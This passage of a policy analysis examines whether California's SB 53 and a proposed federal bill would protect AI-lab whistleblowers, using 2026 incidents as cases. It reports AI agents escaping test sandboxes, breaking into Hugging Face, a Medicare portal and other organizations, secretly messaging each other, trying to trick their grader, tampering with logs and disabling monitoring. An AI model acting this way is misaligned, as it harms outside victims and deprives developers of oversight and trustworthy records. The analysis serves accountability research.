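SB 53 offers whistleblowers no rewards. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their reports, as the SEC does. The SEC pays between 10% and 30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, unless the penalties are very large, because AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers.

Financial motives played a part in only 27% of Beri and Baker's cases. This is weak evidence that rewards matter little, because only four of the 30 people had reported through a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments that found people were more likely to report wrongdoing when they could earn a reward.

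They consider the objection that rewards attract false reports, and reply that these do little damage to compliance if the authorities seldom act on them. That requires enough staff to sort the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. California's attorney general would have to do the same sorting with far less expertise in AI. They also consider the objection that money may weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, and find the experimental evidence conflicting.

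Rewards on the SEC's model would do little under SB 53's current penalties. If the attorney general won the maximum $1 million for one violation, the evaluator would receive $100,000 to $300,000, or six weeks to four and a half months of earnings at the pay assumed above. A report of danger alone would earn nothing, because SB 53 imposes no penalty for the danger. Beri and Baker recognize part of this problem when they recommend penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.

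They also recommend that a whistleblower office include an advice service, which might help the evaluator more. The service would help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules. In California, it could also advise on the danger ground, which is harder to judge.

### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would give insiders clearer remedies. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, and its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

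Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies, and notes that employees couldn't sign away their rights. If the evaluator lost 18 months of salary at $300,000 a year, double back pay would be $900,000, excluding any shares. Luskin adds that the bill would void arbitration agreements, so the evaluator could insist on going to court.

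The bill would also make it easier to qualify for protection. According to Luskin, it has no casualty or property-damage threshold and requires only that the employee report a potential AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith. The evaluator wouldn't have to connect the 6% result to more than 50 possible casualties, but would still have to show that the result fell into one of the bill's categories. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could take their warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority under SB 53.

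Supporters see the bill partly as an answer to agreements like the one Saunders described. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former employees from coming forward. It also reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it.

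The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

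## How misalignment incidents have come to light so far

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and reportedly Google acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. No one has said publicly that an SB 53 report helped reveal any of these intrusions. The table covers the four cases with at least approximate dates, so it omits Meta's. Each delay runs from the start of the event to the first public disclosure.

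| Incident | Date of event (2026) | First public disclosure | Delay | What the developer had said before | Could an SB 53 report have brought it out sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16, by Hugging Face | 5 days (10 until OpenAI's admission) | Nothing about the attack or the warning signs | Perhaps to the company's directors or the state, but not to the public |
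| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | After September 19, by Australia's prime minister | At least 92 days | It had admitted other incidents, and had told only the affected agency about this one | Very probably not |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | July 30, by Anthropic | 91 to 120 days from the earliest | It had disclosed that a Mythos model escaped from an isolated test system | Only if staff knew before July |
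| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Between late July and late September, reportedly by the press | 7 weeks to 5 months | It had disclosed no similar event by late July | Only if staff knew well before the press did |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, first made the attack public. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself but didn't know whose model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on July 20 and admitted its involvement the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

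Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team observed an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack began 14 days later. On August 26, about three months after the first observations, the public learned what these employees had seen.

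Under SB 53, a covered employee who was worried in late May had a few options. The easiest would have been to report through the anonymous internal process, which requires only good faith. If OpenAI had not yet briefed its directors on such reports that quarter, it would have had to do so by June 30, 11 days before the attack began.

A protected report to the attorney general would have been harder to justify. Agents that leave each other messages and use the internet without permission are escaping their developer's control to some extent, but in May, concluding that this could lead to more than 50 casualties would have required a long chain of guesses. The employee could have used the violation ground only if the company had broken a promise in its framework or failed to report a critical safety incident.

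Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer can be a reportable incident even if it causes no harm. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack when they escaped their sandbox. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the limits on reporting when it says that the law requires reports only of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

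Some of the agents' behavior in July looks more like deception. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent days trying to trick the program that scored their answers and tried to tamper with logs. An employee could have argued that tampering with logs subverts the developer's monitoring. But the state later decided that the attack fell below the act's reporting threshold.

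Even a qualifying report might not have prevented the attack, because the attorney general has no deadline for acting on one, and the public would not have heard about the report.

There may have been no suppressed concern to report. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not realize how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. If so, neither the people with the evidence nor the people with the authority to act understood what it meant, and protection from retaliation does little for employees who don't realize that what they have seen is important.

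That is OpenAI's own account, and the company has an interest in describing a missed warning as an honest mistake. Outside investigators have not fully tested this account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They studied the agents' behavior from July 7 to July 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, which excluded the warning signs of May and June.

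According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that thorough investigations require much more access, including complete transcripts and staff interviews. An employee who remembered what the May team had told its managers could have pointed investigators to records outside the agreed dates.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case took much longer to become public. Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on November 23 at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them. The dates here are in Australian time.

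On June 19, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed the agency on September 10.

| Step | Days |
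|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| From the internal record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time between finding the intrusion and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". In mid-September, it promised to report incidents publicly within six business days when they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The promise came too late to apply to this incident, which may also have needed more than a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied from August 12, it would have expired on August 28, 13 days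 before the email.

A whistleblower could not have shortened the 92 days by much. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the intrusion during the first 54 days, so probably no employee could have reported it. After August 12, an employee could have contacted California's attorney general, but SB 53 would very probably not have protected them, because the agent had viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, which is far from a catastrophe, and the act did not require OpenAI to tell Australia.

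The attorney general might not have passed the report to Australia either. SB 53 lets the office share covered employees' reports with other state and federal bodies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. An employee who wrote directly to Services Australia would have had a doubtful claim to protection at best.

The case also shows how a warning can stall after it reaches a government. OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox for security tips, where Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later. They took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability, and they rated the incident low-impact. An employee's report to a state hotline could stall in the same way, particularly if the person who opened it couldn't tell whether 6% was alarming.

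Officials also had reasons to delay publicizing the breach. According to Information Age, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public learned how the warning had moved through the government only because a senator could demand the documents. Similar information would be harder to obtain in California because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

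### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic either to search its old test records or to publish something it had already found. If the company discovered the breaches in July, no employee could have reported them much earlier. If someone discovered one in April, an employee had about three months to report it. If the company knew of a breach before releasing a model and left it out of the transparency report's account of catastrophic risk, the report could have been misleading.

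There is less evidence about Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is doubtful because Anthropic's evaluations began in April. Google reportedly confirmed the intrusions only after a press report. If the reporter's source was a Google employee, SB 53 would not have protected them, because it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

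In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a model escaping its test environment. KQED warned that the other companies' silence didn't mean they had had no such incidents. The warning proved right within weeks, when Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no similar rule requires public disclosure from a company whose model did the hacking. The developer may be the only party that can identify the model. Hugging Face, for example, had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't tell whether the attacker used a commercial model or one that anyone could download.

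### Tests, internal use and released models

All of these intrusions happened in tests or training, not while a customer was using a model. They are evidence about what the models may do when given difficult tasks and fewer safeguards, but they don't show that customers face the same behavior.

GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to the invented case because OpenAI had already released the model when it took a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The company had reduced the model's safeguards for the test, so a customer's version might have behaved differently. Still, a customer deciding what access to give GPT-5.6 Sol would want to know about the incident. SB 53 doesn't require a new transparency report for an unmodified model, so OpenAI did not have to issue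 one.

In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring. This behavior resembles a critical safety incident more closely than the intrusions do, because the agents were interfering with their own developer's monitoring outside a break-in test. Nobody outside the company knows when the behavior was discovered, so they can't calculate the delay or tell whether an employee could have reported a missed 15-day deadline. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press's account of the state's lawsuit.

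None of these cases closely matches the evaluator's finding. That might mean such findings are rare, but they are also much less likely to become public. A model that breaks into a company leaves traces on that company's computers that someone there may notice, whereas the evaluator's result exists only in the developer's records. Even victims can't be relied on to notice an intrusion. Services Australia learned of the one into its portal from OpenAI, 83 days later.

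The 2026 incidents are therefore a poor sample of misalignment findings. They overrepresent dramatic behavior with an outside victim, and may make insiders seem less necessary than they are. If the evaluator's managers kept the 6% figure to themselves, no outside party like Hugging Face would discover it.

### What insiders have said in public

Insiders have spoken publicly about AI risk for years, but their best-known statements don't report findings about particular models. In June 2024, William Saunders and 12 other people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They warned that future systems could cause human extinction and urged companies to end practices that discourage whistleblowing, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

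Saunders was more specific when he testified to the Senate that September. Others could check his account of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements against the documents, but the account concerned the company's contracts, not a model's behavior.

The San Francisco Public Press argues that SB 53 would not have protected many of the insiders who have spoken out from retaliation, either because of the jobs they held or because they spoke before any harm had occurred. The second reason is wrong, because the act protects warnings made before harm occurs. But the conclusion is right for insiders who took their concerns to the public, because SB 53 does not protect public disclosures. It is less clear whether the act would have protected Saunders for his testimony, because he was a former employee speaking to a Senate committee.

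The statements of 2026 followed a similar pattern. In September, current and former Anthropic employees posted warnings on social media about the existential danger of AI. TheWrap reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for companies to slow the development of their models. Attorney General Bonta then told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and called the matter a top priority. General warnings can therefore influence which companies a regulator examines, but they don't identify which test results to ask for.

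After the Hugging Face attack, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that their work at OpenAI had included the question of what happens when models can cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. Herbert-Voss left partly because this was hard to defend against. The statement shows that someone inside OpenAI had anticipated this kind of failure, but it doesn't reveal a test or observation that the company had hidden.

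The employees with specific evidence in this record are the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in late May and the staff who received the alert in June. As far as is publicly known, they kept that evidence inside the company. This isn't surprising, because a test result usually belongs to the employer and is covered by a confidentiality agreement. An employee who wants to speak publicly is much safer sharing a general opinion about extinction, which contains no trade secrets.

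SB 53 leaves this incentive in place because it doesn't protect disclosures to the public. Even if the act worked as its supporters hoped, the public would probably keep hearing general warnings from insiders while detailed evidence went confidentially to the state. A lack of specific public disclosures is therefore only weak evidence that the act has failed.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

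Outsiders have also built cases against developers from public documents. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had just released (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI classified the model as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this classification required special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

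OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that the company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

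The dispute was therefore about both what the framework promised and how autonomous the model was. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording of the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. That is a strong objection, because a promise means little if the company can later say it covers fewer models. But OpenAI may have made an honest drafting mistake, and publishing its interpretation in the system card at least let outsiders challenge it.

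On autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies instead. Outsiders couldn't settle the question without the test results and the experts' reasoning.

An employee could have supplied the missing evidence, such as emails that might show whether OpenAI's safety staff had read the framework in the narrower way before they knew that GPT-5.3-Codex would reach the high-risk level. The attorney general would have had a much better case if that reading first appeared a few days before release, and OpenAI would have had a much better defense if it appeared in meeting notes from a year earlier. The evaluator in the invented case could provide similar evidence if the company claimed that its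 promise to reassess a model had never applied to test results.

SB 53's violation ground would probably have protected an employee who sent such emails to the attorney general, if the emails gave reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its framework. An employee outside the safety team could have relied on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

The same complaint would be harder to make about a newer release, because OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53 and a watchdog would have to find the promise in that document. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires little more than that companies choose a safety plan, follow it and describe it honestly.

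The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have brought a penalty case under SB 53 over the release. It may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may have lacked the evidence to reject it, or may still be investigating.

A similar complaint came three months before SB 53 took effect, so the act could not have applied. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, published the week Governor Newsom signed the act, reported that xAI had violated its new safety policy when it released Grok Code Fast 1. The report relied on company documents and mentioned AI Lab Watch, another watchdog.

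Both complaints concerned released models, which makes them closer to the evaluator's situation than the intrusions are. But both relied on the companies' published promises and on visible signs that the companies had not kept them. Outsiders can check whether a system card mentions a required safeguard, but not a test result that the card leaves out.

### Reports and retaliation suits under SB 53

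By early December 2026, no employee report or retaliation suit under SB 53 appears to have become public. One would expect this if employees weren't using the act, but also if a moderate number were using it as intended.

An anonymous internal report stays inside the company, and the confidentiality rules described earlier keep most reports to the attorney general from the public. The attorney general's office also declines to discuss investigations, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. A report might become public if it led to a lawsuit, but the state could build its case on documents it then obtained from the company and never mention the employee.

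The lack of news about reports is only weak evidence that employees made none. Suppose that each report had a 5% chance of becoming public during the year, independently of the others. If employees had made 20 reports, there would be a 36% chance that none had become public. With five reports, the chance would be 77%. The 5% is a guess, but if the true figure is near it, the lack of news makes hundreds of reports unlikely but does not rule out a dozen.

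The absence of retaliation suits is slightly better evidence, because a lawsuit in open court is normally public. But the act has been in force for only eleven months, and in that time an employee would have had to make a report, suffer retaliation, find a lawyer and file a case. Some employees may have settled before filing, or gone to private arbitration because their contracts required it. Employees would also have no grounds for a retaliation suit if their employers obeyed the law.

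When the attorney general's office sued OpenAI in November, it said that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. These statements could mean that the office had received few useful reports from OpenAI's staff, or that it had received some and wanted the company to confirm them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* named whistleblower protections as a key instrument of transparency, but the state doesn't have to publish anything about their use until the attorney general's annual summaries begin in 2027. A summary with no reports in it would be the first real evidence that covered employees weren't taking their concerns to the state, provided that the office had reviewed everything it received. The summary wouldn't include reports made internally, which only the companies can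 count.
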